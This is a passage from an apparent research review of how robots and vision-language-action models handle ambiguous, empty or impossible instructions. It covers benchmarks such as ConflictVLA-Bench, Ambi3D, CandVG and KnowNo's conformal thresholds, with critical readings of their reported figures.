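A more direct test is to give a VLA an instruction that nothing can satisfy. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) did this in *ConflictVLA-Bench* using LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They altered instructions to contradict themselves, name absent objects, describe the scene wrongly or ask for something physically impossible. This gave 1,413 cases, or 2,826 counting each one with and without a prompt to check the instruction first.

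Without that prompt, the eight VLAs still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs. π0.5 had the highest rate, and it completed 94.5% of the matching valid tasks.

A low figure doesn't mean that a model noticed the problem. The researchers looked at runs in which a VLA failed the altered task after succeeding at the valid version from the same starting position. They measured how much closer the gripper got to the original object, as a fraction of its approach in the valid run. This averaged between 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the model. The arms were mostly still attempting the original task and failing later, which the researchers call "Failed Persistence", so counting these failures as refusals would be a mistake.

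Prompting models to check the instruction did not reliably help. It lowered one model's completion of altered tasks by 20.8 points, but also lowered its success on valid tasks by 38.8 points.

A VLA that acts even when an instruction is impossible seems unlikely to stop when one is ambiguous, since an ambiguous instruction fits several actions and an impossible one fits none. *ConflictVLA-Bench* does not test this inference.

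### When the scene gives the task away

*LangForce* gives a mathematical reason for the earlier finding that VLAs often succeed with no instruction when the scene reveals the task. Let v be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. The training data then can't teach a model to connect its actions to the words.

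The tests behind that finding used LIBERO, whose suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of other objects. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen layout, so only the instruction identifies the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that OpenVLA-OFT, without an instruction, succeeded 96% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal, a sharper contrast than for π0.5. When π0.5 was told "do not" followed by a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

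The effect varies between models. SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, never succeeded on LIBERO-Object without an instruction.

A robot with no instruction often does a task that nobody requested instead of waiting. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT completed the intended task 10 to 13% of the time on LIBERO-Goal when the instruction was gibberish or empty. With ten tasks in the scene, that is about what a robot would score by always doing the same one.

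In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language-action models (VLAs) an empty instruction from 200 starting positions in the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed one of the benchmark's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model also completed a task in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction described an impossible action.

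Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and some teams delete the steps where the arm stays still, so the model is never trained on an example where the right response is to wait. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six.

A different safeguard worked better on empty and meaningless instructions. It compares the movement the model plans for the instruction with the one it plans for an empty string, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. But "pass me the vial" would probably get past this check, because it changes what the arm does.

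VLAs do respond to language, but they use it to retrieve movements learned in training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that for π0.5 and its predecessor, π0, the instruction changes where the arm goes, but mainly by selecting a familiar place. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly found that altered instructions on LIBERO-Goal made a VLA perform other tasks from its training, even when these did not satisfy the request. This kind of response is little help in detecting ambiguity, because an ambiguous instruction will also retrieve a movement.

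### Is the ambiguity in the command or in the model?

Many robots that ask questions do so when their model is unsure of its choice. Ding and colleagues argue that confidence is the wrong measure because it is a subjective state of the model, while ambiguity is an objective property of the instruction and the scene. A model that overlooks one of two vials may be very confident about choosing the other.

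The objection is right that a detector should aim at the objective fact, but that doesn't give anyone direct access to it. The detector Ding and colleagues propose is a vision-language model that judges the objects another program has found. If that program misses the second vial, the model will label the instruction unambiguous. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning cannot recover evidence about objects the system failed to detect.

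Any verdict a robot reaches about whether an instruction is ambiguous is an estimate, and its confidence could be useful evidence if it tracked ambiguity well. A weather forecaster's confidence is also subjective, but we can score it against whether it rained. The problem comes when a robot defines ambiguity by its own confidence, because then there is nothing to check that confidence against.

The distinction also affects what the robot should do next. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model chooses whether to look again, ask the user or commit to a target. Looking again won't help if the robot can read both labels but still can't determine which vial the surgeon wants.

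### Who decides which commands are ambiguous?

An objective property should not depend on who labels it, but the labels come from people. Ding and colleagues had three annotators judge each command and kept only the commands on which all three agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the commands that reasonable people dispute, which are probably among the hardest for a robot.

Suppose each of three annotators independently calls a command ambiguous with probability p. All three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 97% for an obvious case with p = 0.99 but 25% for a borderline one with p = 0.5. Three quarters of such borderline commands would therefore be dropped from the dataset, and the rest would stay with essentially random labels. A score on such a dataset probably overstates how well the detector would do in someone's kitchen.

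Fixed rules avoid the disputes but introduce other errors. Yeke and colleagues had a model describe each image and then used rules to find the ambiguous cases. If the description leaves out a mug, the label may be wrong even if the rules are well written.

There is a deeper problem with annotators, which is that they are strangers to the person giving the command. "Bring me my mug" is ambiguous to someone looking at a shelf of mugs, but clear to a robot that has fetched the same one every morning for a year. A better formula for the task would be

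F : (S, T, H) → y,

where H is everything the person and the robot share from earlier. Yeke and colleagues leave out H deliberately, by assuming that the robot has no previous conversation to draw on.

This objection shows that a label made without history may not hold in a particular home. A check is still needed, because history can suggest the wrong interpretation of a command. For example, someone who always uses the blue mug may want a different one today for a guest.

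### Could asking be just another action?

A capable planner may not need a separate check. If "ask" is one of the actions that π can return, a good planner will choose it whenever asking is better than guessing. *CLARA* puts a clarification step in front of a model, but concludes that future models should learn during training to seek clarification.

Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on holding back to the planners' prompts and retested two of the planners on 1,000 instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 88.3% of them, up from 15.4%, and the Gemini robotics model held back on 90.8%, up from 18.2%. Apparently the models could recognize many of the problems in the instructions before the change, but did not treat stopping as an option.

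Every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The test cannot show whether the prompted planners would also have started questioning clear commands. This is a real risk, since one video model tested by Ding and colleagues flagged at least 88% of each type of ambiguous command but recognized only about 21% of the clear ones.

The objection therefore shows that detection need not be a separate program, but it does not show that success rates are enough. A planner that can ask for clarification is also a detector, so researchers can score its detection by counting the ambiguous commands it acts on and the clear ones it questions.

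Keeping the check outside the planner still has a practical advantage, because a separate program can block the movement. Alt's experiments showed that a model can flag a hazard and then go ahead anyway.

The objection is much weaker for today's VLAs. Most of them have no way to ask, and the prompts that Jang and Hou and their colleagues tried did not reliably make the models stop.

### Can people prevent the problem by speaking clearly?

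Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, found that people often don't know when they are being ambiguous. If they knew, they could rephrase. In 40 pairs, one person read ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey a particular meaning, and then judged whether the other had understood. Twelve of the sentences had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four had an ambiguous word. The researchers had told the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous.

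Speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, according to the summary in *Illusion of Transparency*, but listeners understood them 61% of the time.

The most quoted figure from the experiment is 46%. In the university's news story, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, Schonwlad writes that when speakers thought they were understood, they were wrong in 46% of cases. That does not fit the other numbers, in which speakers were misunderstood 39% of the time and thought they were understood about 72% of the time. The numbers do fit if speakers failed to notice 46% of misunderstandings and wrongly doubted 12% of successes, since 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 is about 0.72. On that reading, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong about a quarter of the time.

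People instructing a robot probably do better than the 39% suggests, because they choose their own words for a scene in front of them. The speakers in the experiment had to use sentences picked for their ambiguity, and they had no tray of objects to look at. But a warning did not eliminate their overconfidence, so a line in the robot's manual about giving clear commands is unlikely to eliminate it in users.

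A listener's confidence does not reliably show that they have understood. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment in which Chinese listeners thought they had identified the speaker's meaning 85% of the time, overestimating their success by 41 percentage points. The speakers overestimated it by 26 points.

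In Keysar and Henly's study, people who overheard the exchanges and knew what the speaker meant did not systematically overestimate how well the message came across, so the overestimation seems to come from being the speaker. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate their clarity more with close friends, so someone who has lived with a household robot for years may word instructions less carefully than a new owner.

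## Detecting ambiguity by examining the scene

Speakers often don't notice that a command is ambiguous, so the robot has to detect the ambiguity itself. The most direct method is to examine the scene, find everything that fits the command, and stop if more than one thing does. However, current models are much better at finding one matching object than at finding all of them.

### A test set of scanned rooms

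Ding and colleagues built Ambi3D, a set of 22,081 commands for 703 indoor scenes, to measure how well models detect ambiguity. The scenes come from ScanNet, a public collection of 3D scans of real rooms. The commands come from three sources:

- GPT-4o made 8,224 of them by rewriting questions that people had asked about the rooms for an earlier dataset. A question about the tallest object on the table became "Please pick up the tallest object on the table".
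- GPT-4o wrote another 7,522 to be ambiguous, following prompts that asked for general nouns, subjective adjectives, viewpoint-dependent phrases or vague verbs.
- Human experts wrote the other 6,335, which sound ambiguous but should have only one reading, such as a request for "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. These catch out a model that flags every mention of a chair when it sees several.

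Three annotators from a trained team of 12 assessed each command using the 3D scan. They agreed that 11,601 commands were ambiguous and 10,480 were clear, probably a far higher share of ambiguous commands than a robot would meet in use. The largest group of ambiguous commands, 5,333, has instance ambiguity, as in "the cup" when there are several cups.

GPT-4o wrote only 7,522 commands that were meant to be ambiguous, so at least 4,079 of the ambiguous commands came from sources that were not. If the experts mostly succeeded in writing clear commands, then about half of the rewritten questions were ambiguous. This suggests that ambiguity easily arises by accident, although a question about a scan differs somewhat from a request to a robot.

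### From a video to a verdict

Ding and colleagues propose AmbiVer, a seven-step detector that uses a video of the room and a record of the camera's position in each frame.

1. **Parse the command.** An ordinary grammar program splits "bring me the red cup on the desk" into an action (bring), a target (cup), an attribute (red) and a relation (on the desk).
2. **Choose frames.** AmbiVer keeps the first frame, then each frame in which the camera has moved more than 15 cm or turned more than 15 degrees since the last one it kept. It adjusts these limits until about 100 frames remain.
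3. **Find candidates.** Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any phrase, draws a box around everything in each frame that looks like the target. One cup may get dozens of boxes.
4. **Merge the boxes.** AmbiVer uses geometry to work out which boxes show the same object.
5. **Pick the best pictures.** It keeps the six objects with the highest detection scores. For each one, it selects a frame that shows the object large, clearly and away from the edge.
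6. **Draw a map.** It turns a 3D scan of the room into a view from above.
7. **Judge.** A VLM, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL (2025), receives the command, the map and the pictures. It answers "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", with the type of ambiguity, an explanation and, if needed, a clarification question.

The VLM receives fewer than five images on average, including the map. Six objects are enough to show that "the chair" is ambiguous, but they may be too few to show that "the chair by the window" is clear, because in a room with ten chairs, the one by the window might not be among the six.

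### Two cups in five frames

The merging step is the heart of the method, because it decides how many cups the VLM thinks there are. A photograph shows the direction of an object from the camera but not its distance. AmbiVer therefore draws a line from the camera's position through each box, and links two boxes from different frames if they meet three conditions:

- The lines pass within 30 cm of each other.
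- The angle between the lines is no more than 60 degrees.
- The smaller box has more than a fifth of the area of the larger one.

Any boxes joined by a chain of links count as one object.

Suppose a room has one cup on a desk and another on a shelf against the opposite wall. Frames 1, 2 and 3 show the desk cup from the left, the center and the right, and frames 4 and 5 show the shelf cup. The five boxes make ten pairs, with these invented measurements:

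| Pair of frames | Gap between lines | Angle | Area ratio | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 cm | 35° | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 5 cm | 35° | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 6 cm | 70° | 0.7 | No, angle too wide |
| 4 and 5 | 3 cm | 20° | 0.9 | Yes |
| 1, 2 or 3 with 4 or 5 (six pairs) | Varies | Over 120° | Varies | No, angle too wide |

Boxes 1 and 3 fail the angle test but are in the same group because both link to box 2. The boxes form two groups in total, so the VLM receives pictures of two cups and can detect that "pass me the cup" is ambiguous.

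Without merging, the VLM would receive five pictures. That would do no harm here, but if the desk cup were the only cup in the room, the VLM could mistake its three pictures for three cups, and the robot would ask a pointless question. When Ding and colleagues removed the merging step, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, and they attribute the drop to this kind of double counting.

The rule can also make the opposite mistake when both cups are on the same table. Suppose the cups are 50 cm apart and the camera films them from 2 m away, always at the same height. One frame, taken half a meter left of center, shows the left cup, and another, taken half a meter right of center, shows the right cup. The two lines of sight cross 2 m behind the cups, at an angle of less than 15 degrees. The boxes are the same size, so the pair meets all three conditions, and AmbiVer counts the two cups as one.

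Ding and colleagues don't describe any check on where the lines meet. They also don't measure how often different objects merge, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. But a single wrong link is enough to join two groups, which would cause the system to miss an ambiguity like the one in "pass me the cup."

### How well it works

AmbiVer classified 66.2% of the commands correctly without any training on the task. The best of ten other models, LLaVA-3D (2025), scored 64.2%, and always answering "ambiguous" would score 52.5%. The ten models date from 2023 to 2025, and there seem to be no published Ambi3D results for any model newer than Qwen3-VL.

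| Commands judged correctly | AmbiVer | LLaVA-3D | Qwen3-VL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.2% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| Instance ambiguity | 53.6% | 59.6% | 27.5% |
| Attribute ambiguity | 87.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| Spatial ambiguity | 78.1% | 62.9% | 48.7% |
| Action ambiguity | 58.6% | 91.0% | 23.3% |
| Clear | 67.7% | 54.3% | 78.2% |

Ding and colleagues write that AmbiVer beats every other model on all metrics, but in their own breakdown, LLaVA-3D did better on three of the four types of ambiguity. When each type is weighted by its number of commands, LLaVA-3D caught about 73% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 65% for AmbiVer. AmbiVer is ahead overall because it raised false alarms on 32% of the clear commands, compared with 46% for LLaVA-3D. LLaVA-3D might be a reasonable choice if missing an ambiguity is much worse than asking an unneeded question.

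The comparison with Qwen3-VL is more favorable to AmbiVer. On its own, Qwen3-VL received eight video frames. Giving it AmbiVer's map and selected pictures instead raised its accuracy by more than nine points and nearly doubled the share of instance ambiguities it caught.

Even so, AmbiVer missed nearly half of the "the cup" cases. Ding and colleagues explain that identical objects are hard to tell apart in cropped pictures and on a map. Their prompt may make this worse by including a warning that several images may show the same object, even though the merging step is meant to have combined those images already. Some of these misses would be harmless in a real home, since the labels do not reliably separate cases where the cups are interchangeable from cases where the choice matters.

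Removing parts of the evidence shows how much the VLM relies on them. With only the text of the command, accuracy was 54.0%, so an untrained model using the wording alone can barely do better than always giving the same answer. Accuracy was 57.0% without the map and 60.7% without the pictures of individual objects.

A check takes 7.5 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, with 5 seconds for the object detector and about 2.5 for the VLM. The breakdown doesn't list any time for building the 3D scan, so a robot in an unfamiliar room might need longer. Ding and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because a robot typically pauses before it moves. That seems right for a robot rearranging chairs, but a surgeon waiting for an instrument would find it very slow.

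### The 84.8% and 71.5% figures

The paper also reports that AmbiVer scored 84.8% on a test set of 2,131 commands from 54 rooms. The other ten models in that comparison had trained on commands from the remaining 649 rooms, and the best scored 82.8%.

The paper doesn't make clear how AmbiVer reached 84.8%. It describes the extra training only for the other models and presents AmbiVer's VLM as untrained for the task. But if the same untrained system produced both results, it must have scored 84.8% in the 54 test rooms and only about 64% in all the others. A gap that large is hard to believe unless the test rooms were unusually easy. Most likely, the researchers trained AmbiVer's VLM too and didn't say so. For a robot in an unfamiliar home, 66.2% is the safer figure to quote.

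Training also improved the other models, by enough to raise doubts about what they learned. LLaVA-NeXT-Video (2024) went from 48.1%, worse than always giving the same answer, to 82.8%. It may have learned to inspect rooms more carefully, but it may also have learned how GPT-4o phrases ambiguous commands, with verbs like "handle" and "adjust" and adjectives like "larger". Training a model on the text alone would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper's text-only test used an untrained model.

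The 71.5% figure comes from a second dataset of 2,079 commands for seven scenes, three of them outdoors. Of these commands, 1,337 are clear, so always answering "unambiguous" would score 64.3%. AmbiVer beats that baseline by about seven points, and none of the other models beats it. This is some evidence that the method works outside scanned rooms, but almost none that it can handle "the cup", because most of the ambiguous commands are spatial and only three involve texture or instance ambiguity.

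### Models notice "it" more often than a second mug

The weakness with identical objects isn't peculiar to AmbiVer. Cecchinato and colleagues found it in a more controlled test, JAG-D, which has 480 Japanese commands paired with images from a robot's point of view. Of these, 232 are ambiguous, split about equally among four causes. Qwen3-VL, in the same 8-billion-parameter version that AmbiVer uses, had this record:

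| Type of command | Example | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted object | "Pass" | 100% |
| Pronoun | "Put it on the table" | 96.7% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | "Pass me the white object" | 54.5% |
| Several objects of the same kind | "Pass me the mug" | 32.8% |
| Clear | "Hand me the notebook" | 94.4% |

It missed 39 of the 58 commands in which several objects of the same kind were in view. Gemma 3 (2025) had a similar pattern, catching 39.7% of those commands but more than 90% of those with a pronoun or an omitted object.

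The high scores are less impressive than they look, because a program without access to the image could get them by flagging every command that contains "it" or names no object. To tell whether "pass me the mug" is ambiguous, a model has to count the mugs in the image.

The 32.8% also depends heavily on the prompt, which was in English and included worked examples. Without the examples, Qwen3-VL caught only 6.9% of the same commands. With a Japanese prompt and no examples, it caught 56.9%, but it also raised false alarms on 17% of the clear commands instead of 6%. Under all four prompts, however, both Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 did worse on the two visual types than on the two linguistic ones.

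EvoVLM-JP, one of three Japanese models from 2024 and 2025 in the test, had perfect recall because it flagged all 480 commands as ambiguous. Its recall is therefore little evidence that it can detect ambiguity.

Cecchinato and colleagues then gave Qwen3-VL the preceding conversation and asked it to locate the object. For commands with an omitted object, its accuracy rose from 24% to 85%. For commands that could refer to several objects of the same kind, it rose only from 55% to 62%, and most of the correct answers without the conversation were probably lucky guesses.

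Across all the ambiguous commands, Qwen3-VL found the right object 69% of the time with the real conversation and 38% with none. An unrelated conversation of the same length also gave 38%, so the improvement came from the conversation's content. The last two turns alone gave 63%, so a robot with limited memory should keep the most recent turns.

Newer models also seem to overlook ambiguity that comes from the scene. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper tells a model which piece to place. The models held back more often as the helper's wording became more ambiguous, but not as the number of pieces that fitted increased. When the pieces appeared as images, GPT-4.1 (2025) asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 (2025) in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 (2026) in 6.2%. Many turns may have needed no question, so the low rates alone don't show that the models failed,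 but they also don't show that later models ask more often.

### Finding one object and finding them all

*Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) introduces CandVG, a benchmark of 1,249 conversations about photographs. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Can you pass me the drink?", and continues with questions and answers that narrow down its meaning. After every turn, the model has to mark the candidate set by drawing a box around each object that the first request could still refer to.

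Every turn is a separate sample, which gives 4,833 in total. Several objects still fit in 2,284 of them and only one fits in the other 2,549. The 18 models comprise eight versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025, and ten models from 2026. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Finds the object when only one fits | Share of candidates found when several fit | Names more than one when only one fits |
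|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | 81.9% | 32.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 78.0% | 59.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) | 76.2% | 48.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 74.3% | 61.7% | 15.3% |
| RynnBrain 8B (2026) | 69.1% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (2025) | 62.2% | 53.8% | 74.2% |

Qwen3.5 27B was the best of the 18 models at the usual task of finding a single object, but when there were several candidates, it found only a third of them. A model that always named exactly one correct object would do nearly as well, finding about 32% of the candidates in these samples. People find it much easier to list the candidates. Two annotators working on the same conversations agreed on well over 90% of them.

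Inadumi and colleagues identify two causes. The first is a failure to generate candidates, where the model produces no box for some of the objects that fit the request. The second is premature commitment, where the model selects one or two objects while the request is still ambiguous.

They tested the first cause by giving the models boxes for all the correct candidates and asking them to select from these. InternVL3.5 4B went from finding 26% of the candidates to 79%, so most of its trouble had been in generating them. Qwen3.5 27B improved much less, from 33% to 49%. It left out about half the boxes even though all of them were correct, which premature commitment can explain but a failure to see the objects can't.

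Some models instead list too many objects. Qwen3-VL 4B found more candidates than the larger Qwen3.5 models, but it didn't drop them as the conversation ruled them out. It named more than one object in 74% of the samples where only one fitted, so a robot that asked a question whenever this model listed two objects would often ask unnecessary questions.

Training a model for robotics did not reliably help. RynnBrain 8B and Cosmos-Reason2 8B (2026) both start from Qwen3-VL and add training on physical tasks. Qwen3-VL 8B found 40% of the candidates, while RynnBrain found 24% and Cosmos-Reason2 46%.

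Inadumi and colleagues told the models to work out what kind of object the request describes, list every example in the image, and then remove those that the conversation contradicts. With these instructions, the share of candidates that the three largest open models found rose by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Among the small models, which would be cheaper and faster for a robot to run, one improved and two got worse.

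These results are better for detection than they look, because finding two candidates is enough to show that a robot should ask. But the robot needs the full list of candidates to ask a useful question. "The red one or the blue one?" doesn't help someone who wants the green one, and a person in a hurry may just pick one of the two.

CandVG also leaves out much of a robot's situation. It includes no pointing gestures, and it uses still photographs, so a model can't move to see behind a box.

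### Preparing the room in advance

A robot that works in one room can do much of the work of examining it before anyone gives an instruction. *SaaF* (Yano, Kanaoka and colleagues, 2026) builds a 3D model of a scene from photographs and has GPT-4o write about 100 labels for each object, from specific ones like "red apple" to general ones like "fruit". A small network then learns to turn each label into a point in space. A label that fits one object lands far from the center, in that object's direction, while one that fits several objects is pulled in several directions and ends up near the center.

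The distance from the center therefore measures how specific a word is in that scene. In a scene with a tart and some green grapes, "food" scored 0.10 and "fruit" scored 0.53. In another, with a red apple and a green one, "apple" scored 0.32 and "red apple" scored 0.60. The system treats a term as ambiguous if it scores below a chosen threshold. A query takes about 6 milliseconds, which is over a thousand times faster than an AmbiVer check.

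Yano and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 separates the ambiguous queries from the clear ones in the scene with the apples. But the only kitchen tool in that scene was a spatula, and "kitchen tool" still scored 0.44, so the threshold would wrongly flag it as ambiguous. They tested a handful of queries in a few scenes and set the threshold by hand, so nobody yet knows the error rate. The network also learns one specific scene, so if someone puts a second spatula on the table, "spatula" will keep its old score until the system updates its model.

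Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, store the scene as a graph of objects, their attributes and their relationships. A language model looks up the parts relevant to a command, so it can identify the source of the ambiguity and ask about it. Objects should be easier to count from a stored list than from a set of pictures, but the language model cannot find an object that is missing from the graph.

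### Asking, then moving a real arm

AmbResVLM is one of the few detectors of this kind that have controlled a robot. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025), Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues built it from Molmo-7B, an open VLM from September 2024 that can point to objects in an image. They trained it on a few hundred examples, each pairing an image with a command.

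AmbResVLM first lists the objects that the command mentions, decides whether the command is ambiguous, and gives a reason. If the command is ambiguous, the model asks the person a question, combines the answer with the original command, and points to the right objects in the image. Another program then outlines those objects for the robot. The model must write its decision in a fixed format, with a true-or-false field for ambiguity, so the rest of the system can read it reliably.

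AmbResVLM detected ambiguity poorly. On photographs of an office and a kitchen, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous commands, but only 48% of its flags were correct. Half the commands in the dataset are ambiguous, so flagging every command would catch all the ambiguous ones and be correct 50% of the time. AmbResVLM's results imply that it flagged about 85% of the clear commands, a higher rate than for the ambiguous ones. In a simpler simulated scene with blocks and bowls, it did about as well as flagging everything would.

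Errors in recognizing objects don't fully explain the detectors' mistakes. The detector that Ren and colleagues proposed in *Robots That Ask For Help* received a perfect list of the objects in each scene, yet only 47% of its flags on the photographs were correct.

The results with a real arm look much better. The arm learned three tasks from five demonstrations each: placing a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray. It then performed 20 trials of each task under four conditions. With AmbResVLM it succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the best version without it.

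Most of that difference comes from trials in which the person wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one. In those trials, the version without AmbResVLM succeeded 10% of the time and the version with it 97%. The version without it finds objects by their resemblance to the demonstrations, so the person cannot tell it which cup to take. When every object was distinct or the clutter shared only a color with the target, the average success rates of the two versions differed by less than four percentage points.

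The arm trials therefore show that a robot does much better when it can use a description of the object the person wants. They don't show that AmbResVLM asks for one only when needed. The success rate doesn't count unnecessary questions, so a robot that asked about every command could have scored just as high.

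## Detecting ambiguity from the model's own uncertainty

A robot can also look for signs of an ambiguous command in its planner's uncertainty. If a language model gives a 50% probability to the plastic bowl and 45% to the metal one, the command probably fits both, while if it gives 98% to one of them, the command is probably clear. Checking these probabilities takes little extra work and can reveal ambiguity about verbs and places as well as objects.

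Detecting ambiguity from a model's uncertainty works only if the uncertainty comes from the command. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input and would remain even with a perfect model, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Ambiguity is aleatoric, but a model's answers can vary because of either kind.

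The opposite problem is a confident answer to an ambiguous command, which gives the robot no warning. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where the input has several likely meanings but the model puts nearly all its probability on one output.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

The current approach largely began with KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

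1. A language model reads the command and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes four different actions the robot could take next. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them.
2. The model then sees the options labeled A to E and has to name the correct one. The program records the probability of each letter, not just the model's answer.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
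4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against long options. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer sentences score lower whatever they mean. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on commands with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. The robot asked for help 100% of the time when it used sentence probabilities and 79% of the time when it used letters.

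### Setting the threshold

A language model's probabilities often don't match how often it is right, so a threshold picked by hand doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. Conformal prediction instead calculates the threshold from examples with known answers.

Suppose there are N examples. Let f(xᵢ)_yᵢ be the probability that the model gave the right option yᵢ in example i, and define the score

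κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)_yᵢ,

which is high when the model gave the right option a low probability. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The cutoff is then

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new command x, the robot keeps the options

C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

This invented example has nine practice commands, far fewer than a real system would use. The model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.66, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.12. The scores are therefore 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.34, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88.

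For a success rate of 80%, ε is 0.2 and (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, so q̂ is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. Now someone says "place the bowl in the microwave":

| Option | Probability | Kept for a 70% target (at least 0.55) | Kept for 80% (at least 0.30) | Kept for 90% (at least 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.56 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
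| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | No | No | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the drawer | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No | No | No |

Whether KnowNo treats a command as ambiguous depends partly on the success rate the user wants. For the same command and scene, the robot asks which bowl to use if the target is 80% or 90%, but puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking if the target is 70%.

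Nine examples are too few for a target of 95%. The formula requires the tenth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

If the new command comes from the same source as the nine practice commands, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

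### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over all the sets of practice commands that someone might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a much lower success rate. With nine examples, the user can be 99% sure only that the success rate is at least about 46%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. With that many, a user who wants to be 99% sure of a success rate of at least 85% has to aim for about 89%.

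Their guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the choice of examples, the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks. It depends on four conditions:

- The new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, with the same mix of scenes, commands and intentions.
- The person answers accurately, and supplies the right action if the robot hasn't listed it.
- The text that the planner receives describes the scene correctly.
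- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.

The last condition did not hold in a test with a real robot in an office kitchen. The plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its arm failed at about one action in seven.

The first condition will often fail outside a laboratory. Derner points out that the guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes. For example, a robot calibrated in one family's kitchen has no guaranteed success rate in the neighbors' kitchen.

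Even when all four conditions hold, KnowNo does not guarantee that its questions are necessary. A worse model can meet the same target by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which favored options D and E over A and B, the plans were still right 87% of the time. But the share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%, even though the commands were no more ambiguous.

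KnowNo also doesn't guarantee that the robot will ask a question when the command is ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a Sprite and a Coke are on the counter, and the person says "Put the soda in the drawer." There are two drawers, so the command has four readings. KnowNo kept only one of them, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. That counts as a success under KnowNo's guarantee, but an ambiguity detector should have flagged the command.

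The guaranteed success rate is also an average over all commands. If 80% of commands are clear and the robot gets all of those right, it can fail on three quarters of the ambiguous ones and still succeed 85% of the time. A hospital concerned that the robot might choose the wrong vial would need a guarantee for ambiguous commands specifically.

Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when someone asks for "a cola" and would be happy with Coke or Pepsi. Ren and colleagues then calibrate on whichever acceptable option the model rates highest, so the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one acceptable option. The set may still contain both, in which case the robot will ask the person to choose even though either would do.

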